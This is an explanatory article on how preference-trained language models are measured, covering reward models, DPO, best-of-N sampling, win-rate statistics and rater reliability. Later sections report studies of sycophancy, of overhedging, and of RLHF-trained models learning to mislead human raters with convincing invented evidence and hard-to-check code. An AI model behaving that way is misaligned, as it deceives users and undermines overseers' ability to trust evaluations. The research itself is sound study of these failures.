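# Measuring what language models gain from learned rewards: metrics for generated text and their limits

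## How models learn from preferences, and what counts as a gain

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. In the first and longest stage of training, it learns to imitate a very large body of human text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes two problems with using imitation to train models to write summaries. The training objective treats an invented fact the same as a harmless choice of synonym, and it pushes the model to copy poor examples as well as good ones. Developers therefore add a second stage, in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes answers like the chosen ones more probable. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first used it in 2017 on simulated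 robots and Atari games. Stiennon's team at OpenAI applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to a wide range of instructions with InstructGPT, a family of models built on GPT-3.

To measure whether the second stage improves a model's text, researchers have relied on hired raters, formulas that score text, other language models acting as judges, visitors to public voting sites and the users of finished products. The results are hard to interpret without knowing what the training optimises, which is narrower than the word "preferences" suggests.

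### From choices to scores

Ouyang and colleagues started with prompts, most of which OpenAI's customers had typed into a web interface for earlier models. About 40 hired raters wrote demonstration answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. The fine-tuned model served as the reference policy, which is the version that exists before preference training begins. A "policy" in this field is a language model viewed as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

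Raters then ranked four to nine model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one the rater preferred. To save money, the team had a single rater label most comparisons. Other projects don't use people to label the pairs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardBench 2* that the labels can also come from automatic checks of correctness or from another language model.

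The pairs go into training the reward model. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, a score for the whole answer. To connect scores with choices, developers borrow a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of choosing item A over item B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. With r for the logarithm of strength, the formula becomes

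P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is about 0.69.

Training compares such predictions with the raters' choices. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave the chosen answer. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the rater chose B, it is −log 0.31, or about 1.17. A reward model that scored all answers alike would have a loss of −log 0.5, or about 0.69, on every pair, so an average loss below 0.69 means the scores carry some information about the choices.

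The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to both scores gives 6.2 and 5.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the probability stays at 0.69 and the loss at 0.37. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that is best under the usual training objective. An average reward of 2.0 therefore means nothing on its own, because raw reward has no natural zero.

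Developers set the zero point of reward scores by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the raters' demonstrations averaged 0, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. After such a shift, a score of 2.0 means two units above the average for the human-written text. But the training loss also leaves a separate offset undetermined for each prompt, and a single shift for the whole reward model does not fix these. A higher average on cooking questions than on tax questions may therefore reflect only the offsets. Two policies can still be compared on the same prompts, because the offsets cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

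### Optimising against the score

In the reinforcement learning stage the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (in both OpenAI projects proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this, without any human labels. What the algorithm maximises is the score minus a penalty:

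r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training, π_ref the reference policy, and β a number the developer sets. The average of the logarithm over answers drawn from π is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref, which measures how far training has moved the policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical. If every answer π gives is e (about 2.7) times as probable as it was under π_ref, the divergence is 1 nat, the unit used with natural logarithms.

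Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most likely to be reliable. If the policy is optimised too far against the reward model, the score can keep rising while people like the answers less, which is called overoptimisation.

KL divergence also measures how much optimisation has taken place in an experiment. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (the law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target) pairs it with the average true reward, which measures how well the optimisation has worked. For example, suppose a filter draws answers from the reference policy until one passes a test. If one answer in 16 passes, the filtered policy has a KL divergence of log 16, or 2.77 nats, from the reference policy.

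A close relative of that filter, best-of-N sampling, needs no further training of the policy at all. The reference policy writes N answers, and the one with the highest score goes to the user. Many papers give its KL divergence as

log N − (N − 1)/N,

which comes to about 1.84 nats at N = 16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and in general not the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with only two possible answers, each with probability one half. However large N grows, the most that selection can do is to settle on the better answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula climbs without limit. It is close to the truth when the N samples are unlikely to contain repeats. That is plausible for a long essay and much less so for a yes-or-no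 question.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the win rate is at most N/(N + 1) when the same reward is used to select and compare answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the best-of-N answer beats a fresh answer from the reference policy.

| N | KL divergence, upper bound (nats) | Win rate by the selecting reward, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
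| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

The win rates in the last column follow from counting. With 16 candidates and one fresh answer from the same source, each of the 17 is equally likely to score highest. The selected candidate therefore beats the fresh answer 16 times in 17, or about 94% of the time. This doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model, so even one that assigned scores at random would give its own selections the same win rate.

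Rafailov and colleagues found a third way to optimise, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does away with the separate reward model. They begin with the same objective, reward minus the KL penalty. Its best possible solution has an exact form: the ideal policy takes each answer's probability under the reference policy, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

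r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula like any other per-prompt constant. A developer can then compute the loss from preference pairs and the probabilities that the trained and reference policies assign to each answer. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer relative to the reference policy and halved that of the rejected one. The log ratios then differ by log 4, or 1.39. With β at 0.1, the implied score difference is 0.14, the predicted preference is 0.53 and the loss is 0.63, down from 0.69 at the start. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better at summarising and single-turn dialogue. DPO makes the same assumption about how people choose,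 so it doesn't correct for flaws in their choices.

### The chain of stand-ins

The core problem, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, is that developers cannot write down what people want from an answer as a precise loss function, so they collect people's choices between answers instead. This creates a chain that starts with a person's values, followed by their considered judgement of two answers (the judgement they would reach with time to think and check), the choice they record, the reward model's prediction of that choice, and the finished policy's score on some evaluation. Each stage after the first stands in for the one before it and can fail to capture part of it.

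Even a considered choice between two texts shows only a small part of what someone values. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert cites the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947), under which preferences that satisfy four axioms can be represented by a single utility function. Lambert argues that the preferences RLHF collects satisfy essentially none of these axioms, because they change over time, depend on framing, can be circular, and mix many qualities. That seems too strong when one answer gets a sum right and the other gets it wrong, but about right for a choice between two poems. The same lecture mentions the economist Albert Hirschman's point that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may value candour but, even after reflection, pick the kinder of two reviews of their novel.

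The recorded choice can differ from considered judgement for more ordinary reasons. The rater may be in a hurry, lack the expertise, or have to guess what whoever wrote the prompt wanted; Ouyang and colleagues note that their raters were not the people who had written the prompts. Instructions matter too. Stiennon and colleagues supervised raters more closely because an earlier project had produced summaries that raters scored highly but the researchers thought were fairly poor. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some recorded answers express no preference at all, because people asked for an opinion they do not hold will make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The verdict can therefore depend on which annotators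 are kept, but this does not mean the consistent annotators were right, since a person can be consistently careless.

The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the raters it had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6% accuracy. The raters themselves agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. If raters are interchangeable and choose independently, the best accuracy any predictor could reach is about 73% if the disagreement is concentrated in near-tied pairs, and about 84% if it is spread evenly over all pairs. The reward model was therefore somewhere between almost as accurate as possible and about eleven points short, and the published averages don't settle which. Accuracy also doesn't show that a single score can't distinguish divided raters from indifferent ones. If half the raters firmly prefer a blunt answer and half a gentle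 one, the best-fitting difference in score is zero, as it would be if no rater had a preference.

The final evaluation may use different criteria from those used in training. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The evaluation may also be too similar to the reward model. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics both score the quality of a text and share weaknesses, such as giving higher scores for irrelevant features. If both give longer texts higher scores, a wordier policy will appear to have improved on both. Fresh human comparisons avoid the reward model's mistakes, but they still record only which text raters choose, and they repeat any error the raters made the first time.

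### Three claims in one phrase

"Alignment improved" may mean that the reward rose. That is a fact about the optimiser and may imply little else, as the random reward model with its 94% win rate shows. It may also mean that people prefer the new answers. Supporting that claim takes new human comparisons on prompts not used in training, and the result holds only for those people and prompts. Or it may mean that the answers are better for people because they contain fewer falsehoods, lead to better decisions, and leave the reader better off a month later. To support that, someone has to check the facts or follow what happened to the reader.

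In practice, a model can earn more reward and please its raters without giving users better answers. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The team suspected that its instructions to reward humility about what one knows had led raters to prefer hedged answers, and that the reward model had learned this preference and trained the policy to hedge. If so, the reward and the raters' preference rose together while the person asking about the pumpkin got a worse answer. The interests of a model's business customers and their users can also conflict. The same paper gives the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps users on its platform as long as possible, which the users may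 not want. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and themselves, and not with "human values" more broadly.

### Reliability and validity

Two ideas from measurement theory, reliability and validity, help sort the evidence. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated or when a different rater uses it, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Reliability is much easier to check because it only requires repeating the measurement.

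Gehrmann reports an experiment in which language models agreed with each other more often than with human annotators. Several models, given the same instructions as the annotators, judged whether each of 7,793 summaries of news articles made only claims that the article supported. The two with the largest reasoning budgets, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, but the models matched the human labels on only about 70% to 74% of the summaries. A team that looked only at the first figure would think it had an excellent metric. Gehrmann interprets the result as a sign that the two models rely on similar features of the text, which need not be the features that make a claim supported.

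The human labels may also be wrong. Annotators agreed with each other on 73% of cases, so some of the mismatch must come from noise in the labels, and the language models may have been right about some of the disputed summaries. Agreement figures don't show which ones, so someone has to check the article for the claim. Much of what people ask a chatbot has no source article to check, and the evidence of quality is another person's preference.

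## Side-by-side comparisons by hired raters

When researchers can't judge an answer against a source text, they usually show someone two answers side by side and ask which is better. Most of the early evidence that preference training improves a model's text came from these comparisons, using raters hired by the developers and prompts the models had not seen in training.

### Setting up a comparison

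The evaluator runs two systems on each prompt and shows a rater both answers without revealing which system wrote which. The order should be random, because some raters favour the answer they read first. Suppose two systems are equally good, but in one comparison out of ten the rater picks the first answer regardless of content. If system A always comes first, it wins those 10% plus half of the other 90%, for a win rate of 55%. With random order, this bias adds noise but favours neither system.

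Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so the test set held no prompts from anyone whose prompts were used in training. A random split would have left the two sets less separate, because a customer building a product may send many variations on one request, and some would have ended up in each set.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count comparisons in which the rater sees little difference. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had raters mark how strongly they preferred an answer, and excluded comparisons with the weakest mark from their datasets. Excluding near-ties can change a win rate a good deal. Suppose raters see a clear difference in 300 of 500 comparisons and choose the new model in 180 of them, while the other 200 are near-ties. The new model's win rate is 56% (280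 of 500) if each near-tie counts as half a win, and 60% (180 of 300) if near-ties are dropped.

### The founding studies, 2020 to 2022

Stiennon and colleagues compared their models' summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, 43% of the time. Perfect imitation would have produced a win rate of 50%, so the smaller model must have learned something from the raters' choices that the users' summaries did not contain.

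The feedback-trained models also wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. To control for length, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicted the preferred summary from the system that wrote it and the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate preferences at equal lengths. This lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's preference rate against the users' summaries by about five points, to around 65%. Length therefore explained roughly a quarter of the model's lead over 50%. The regression doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so the adjustment may also have removed some real improvement.

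Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage (how much of the post's important information the summary includes), accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback-trained models scored higher on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. Summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for those written by Reddit users and 20% for those from a supervised model of the same size.

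Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to the much broader range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and to the supervised model it was trained from in 73.4 ± 2%. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. A second group of raters, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the model probably had not just learned the quirks of the first 40 people. But the second group came from the same two hiring channels, so the test gives little evidence about people who would never take such work. Raters in the second group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, somewhat more than the 72.6% in the first group, even though they had not taken a screening test.

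Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had workers compare replies within conversations instead of single answers. A crowdworker typed a message, saw two replies, chose one, and continued the conversation from it. In one version, the worker asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, the worker tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. The team largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

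When the two replies came from different models, the team calculated a win rate from the raters' choices and converted it into Elo scores. A model that leads by Δ Elo points wins a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) of comparisons. This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with one unit of reward-model score equal to about 174 Elo points. The main baseline was a 52-billion-parameter model that behaved much as if every conversation began with examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

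The team also hired professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gave high-quality replies. Crowdworkers preferred the trained model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time, a lead of about 49 Elo points. Bai and colleagues advise caution with this result because the conversations may not represent real tasks and nobody was trying to make the model fail.

### How far chance can move a win rate

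Suppose raters choose the new model in 280 of 500 independent comparisons. The win rate p is 56%, and its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.56 × 0.44/500),

or about 2.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 51.6% to 60.4%. The new model is probably ahead, but the lead could be slight or substantial. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many comparisons.

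The ± margins in different papers don't always mean the same thing. Ouyang and colleagues give 95% intervals, and ±3 points at 85% is about what 540 independent comparisons would produce. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports a win rate of 57.0 ± 5.0% over the strongest baseline for a summariser trained on 100 pieces of human-written feedback. Five points is about one standard error for 100 comparisons, and the paper's other margins are also consistent with standard errors. If the margin is a standard error, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 67%. That range includes 50%, so the result is compatible with no improvement over the baseline.

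These calculations assume that comparisons are independent, but several ratings of the same prompt are not. If the new model writes a poor answer to a question about mortgages, five raters will all tend to prefer the other answer. Their choices are strong evidence about that answer but much weaker evidence about how the model handles other questions.

Suppose the same 280 wins in 500 came from 100 prompts with five raters each. At a win rate of 56%, two raters choosing independently would agree 51% of the time. If they actually agree 73% of the time, the correlation between their choices is (0.73 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 0.45. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per prompt and ρ is this correlation. The factor here is 2.8, so the 500 ratings carry as much information as about 178 independent ones. The interval widens to between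 48.7% and 63.3%, which includes 50%.

Ouyang and colleagues encountered this dependence during training. When they shuffled all the pairs from their raters' rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together. Comparisons within a conversation are also linked. In the data of Bai and colleagues, a typical conversation contains about four comparisons, each continuing from the reply the worker chose before. At one stage, roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80% of that data. An evaluator can account for these links by resampling whole prompts or conversations, with all their ratings, and measuring how much the win rate varies. If a few people made most of the choices, the evaluator needs to resample the raters too.

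On a fixed budget, rating 500 prompts once each gives a more precise win rate than rating 100 prompts five times. But single ratings can't be used to measure how often raters disagree, and disagreement affects the win rate.

### What disagreement does to a win rate

Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each rater picks it with probability a, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 73% of the time, as raters did in the main evaluation by Stiennon and colleagues, a is about 0.84.

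The raters' errors pull the win rate towards 50%. If the new model's answer is better on 70% of prompts and raters pick the better answer 84% of the time, they choose the new model's answer correctly in 59% of comparisons (0.70 × 0.84) and by mistake in 5% (0.30 × 0.16), so its measured win rate is about 64%.

| Agreement between two raters | Chance that each is right | Observed win rate when the true one is 70% |
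|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75% | 60% |
| 73% | 84% | 64% |
| 77% | 87% | 65% |
| 90% | 95% | 68% |

The first row matches the agreement that Bai and colleagues found between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons. The figure may be a little low. The team suspected that the sample was poor, since their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

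Using the majority choice of three raters raises the chance of a correct verdict from 84% to 93%, and a true win rate of 70% then appears as 67%. Two laboratories could therefore test the same pair of models and publish different win rates only because one paid for three ratings per prompt.

If each rater were right 84% of the time, raters would choose the new model in only 84% of comparisons even if it were better on every prompt. Raters chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, which would mean that it gave the better answer practically every time. More likely, rater accuracy varies from pair to pair. Nearly everyone prefers an answer that addresses the question to one that goes off topic, and most of the disagreement is about close pairs.

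At the extreme, raters might agree unanimously on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, which would also produce 73% agreement. An observed win rate of 64% would then mean that the new model wins about 80% of the clear pairs and that the other 54% show no difference. The same overall agreement rate could arise if raters were equally fallible on every pair. Repeated ratings of the same pairs can distinguish these cases by showing whether disagreement is concentrated in some of them.

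Raters can also make the same mistake. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. When a false address impresses both raters, they agree on the wrong reply, and the formula overstates their accuracy. Language models can share mistakes too. In Gehrmann's news-summary experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 89% of the time, which by the formula would make each of them right about 94% of the time. If the human labels were right 84% of the time, each model should then have matched them on about 80% of the summaries, but Gehrmann found matches on only 70% to 74%.

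Some pairs of texts have no correct winner. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 model-written replies about mental health, and traced the psychiatrists' poor agreement to coherent but incompatible clinical approaches. When raters disagree for this reason, correcting a win rate for "error" would produce a precise estimate of a correct preference that does not exist.

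### Against which baseline, and on which prompts

A win rate depends as much on the losing system as on the winning one. GPT-3 had not learned to follow instructions, so two members of Ouyang's team each spent an hour looking for a prefix to every prompt that would make it do so. With the better prefix added to GPT-3's prompts, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71 ± 4%.

For their main charts, the same team used the 175-billion-parameter supervised model as a common opponent because its performance was near the middle of the range. This was a sensible choice because win rates bunch together at the extremes, so large and small improvements look much the same against a very weak opponent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-unit increase in score raises a win rate of 50% to 73%, but a win rate of 95% only to 98%.

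Readers often compare two systems by their results against a common opponent, which can mislead. The summariser in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* won 51% of comparisons with human-written summaries, while its strongest baseline won 44%. From these figures, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the summariser would beat the baseline 57% of the time. The direct comparison also gave 57%, with the wide margin of error already described.

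The prediction fails for InstructGPT. It won 73.4% of comparisons with the supervised model, while FLAN, here a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on a collection of public language tasks, won 29.8%. From these rates, InstructGPT should win 87% of comparisons with FLAN, but it won 78 ± 4%. Rater error may account for most of the gap. Removing the estimated error from both win rates, combining them, and adding the error back gives about 81%, which is within the measured interval.

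The standard set by human-written text also varies. Stiennon and colleagues tested their summarisers on news articles too, and raters scored the first three sentences of an article higher than the summary written by people for the dataset. Beating those human summaries was therefore not much of an achievement. Beating human summaries was harder in the language-feedback experiment, where InstructGPT won only 35% of comparisons with them.

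The choice of prompts also matters, because a win rate is an average over the prompts in the test set. A model that wins 70% of comparisons on writing tasks and 45% on factual questions scores 64% overall if three-quarters of the prompts ask for writing, and 51% if only a quarter do. In the data of Ouyang and colleagues, about 57% of prompts asked for open-ended text or ideas and about 18% for classification or answers to questions. They give this as one reason why InstructGPT beat FLAN, whose training tasks leaned toward classification and question answering.

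Because prompts written for InstructGPT might put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, the team also repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 models. The results did not change significantly, although InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger model sizes. However, both sets of prompts came from OpenAI's own customers. For most of the project, the company admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its employees, which biased the group towards the employees' networks.

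Raters' expectations can also shift. Bai and colleagues found smaller Elo gaps between their older models than in an earlier experiment. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models sampled text, but suggested that the workers might also have changed or grown used to better models.

### Direction without size or kind

A win rate records only which answer raters chose, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. Suppose a new medical assistant words 95 answers out of 100 a little more clearly than its predecessor but gets a drug dose dangerously wrong in the other five. Careful raters who catch every error will still prefer it 95% of the time. Converting the result into Elo points doesn't help, because Elo measures how consistently people choose one system over another, not how much they care about the difference. Bai and colleagues recorded how strong each preference was, but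 they dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

Scoring each answer separately provides some of the information that a win rate leaves out. In the summarisation study, the share of summaries with perfect scores rose from 20% to 45%, which indicates that raters considered many more of them excellent. A win rate alone could not have shown this. But one rater's 7 may be another's 5, a problem that side-by-side choices avoid because they don't require raters to share a scale.

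To learn how a model has improved, evaluators have to ask about specific faults. Ouyang and colleagues had raters mark whether answers contained invented information, on tasks such as summarising where everything in the answer should come from the prompt. Raters found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. Several other faults, including sexual or violent content, were too rare in the customers' prompts for the team to find a significant difference. The team first asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but stopped because raters had to guess how someone would use the text.

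Bai and colleagues measured helpfulness and harmlessness in separate comparisons. Models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful replies than models trained for both, a difference that a win rate on ordinary requests for help would not have shown.

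## Experiments on the raters: what their choices track

Asking raters about specific faults helps only if the raters can find those faults. Researchers have studied what raters respond to by changing the wording of answers while keeping the task the same, training models to gain raters' approval, and secretly changing what raters saw.

### Confident wording and factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had one group of crowdworkers check 900 texts, most of them written by models, for ten kinds of error. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misreporting information from the prompt lowered it much less.

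Either the raters cared little about facts or they missed the errors. A second experiment suggests that they missed them. The team gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of about 300 themselves.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
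|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures exclude answers in which the model refused the request. The crowdworkers flagged cautious answers three times as often as assertive ones, while the researchers flagged cautious answers half as often as assertive ones. The sample covered five styles (two others varied the complexity of the language), so the researchers' percentages are each based on at most 60 answers, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The gap between the two groups on assertive answers is far too large to be chance. The researchers admit that they were not strictly unbiased judges.

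Raters' overall impressions of an answer also affected which errors they marked. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer the model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. A list of separate faults may therefore partly measure whether the rater liked the answer.

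Ratings of quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68, which could mean that assertiveness leads raters to score answers higher or that good answers sound assertive. If assertiveness raises scores, preference training should make models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. But the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

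### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour answers that agree with the person asking. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, in all five assistants they tested. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

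All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the team looked for a cause in the preference data. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression on these labels predicted the raters' choices in 71.3% of new pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

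No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. The regression can't account for features missing from the list or for mistakes in GPT-4's labels. In a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues paired well-written answers that confirmed a user's mistaken belief with answers that corrected it. People tended to prefer the correction, though not reliably.

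Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade both how far an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On 299 examples, the grader matched the majority judgment of three of the researchers 92% of the time. The Meta team applied the grader to Anthropic's data, votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

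| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and only 3.4 for invalid moral ones, which is hard to explain by a general preference for flattery. Chatbot Arena showed the opposite pattern, with 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 for invalid moral ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such differences partly to whom each project asked and how it posed the question. The datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so the comparison can't isolate that cause.

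Both studies find a modest overall preference for agreement and differ mainly in how they describe it. Even a modest preference can matter once a policy is trained to maximise reward. When Sharma's team optimised answers more strongly against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

### Approval without accuracy

Training can teach a model to exploit what raters overlook. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured approval and accuracy separately, before and after training, on two tasks with known answers.

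In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, another model of about the same size wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could write their own tests and run the code. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

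The team trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the team had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so it rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. A pilot study had shown that raters relied on a few simple tests of their own.

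| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely increased in any of the three cases. After the first kind of training, raters' judgments were less accurate than random guessing.

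Raters judging programs spent slightly longer after the model's training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the case, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. When the team instead rewarded only correct answers, accuracy improved and raters' approval of wrong answers rose much less. The flaws in the reward therefore seem to be responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

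Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Training also made the generated programs harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout let raters find the mistake.

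The programming result follows partly from the design, because the reward and the raters both relied on easy tests. The Chatbot Arena result is stronger evidence, since those votes had nothing to do with this task. But the time limit probably made the problem worse. A 5,000-token passage is nearly 4,000 words and takes about 15 minutes to read. In three minutes, a rater could search it for a quotation but otherwise had to rely on the model's argument.

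### Whether a choice expresses a preference

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well people keep track of what they chose. In the original psychology experiment, participants pick one of two photographs of faces. The experimenter then secretly swaps the photographs, hands them the one they rejected, and asks why they chose it. Most people don't notice the swap, an effect known as choice blindness.

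Wu had 50 online participants each compare 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. For ten of the pairs, they then had to justify their choice in writing with one answer on the screen. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unchallenged. The 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2% treats the swaps as independent, but the 18 objections came from 11 people, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater. The sample of 50 people is also small and came from one recruitment site.

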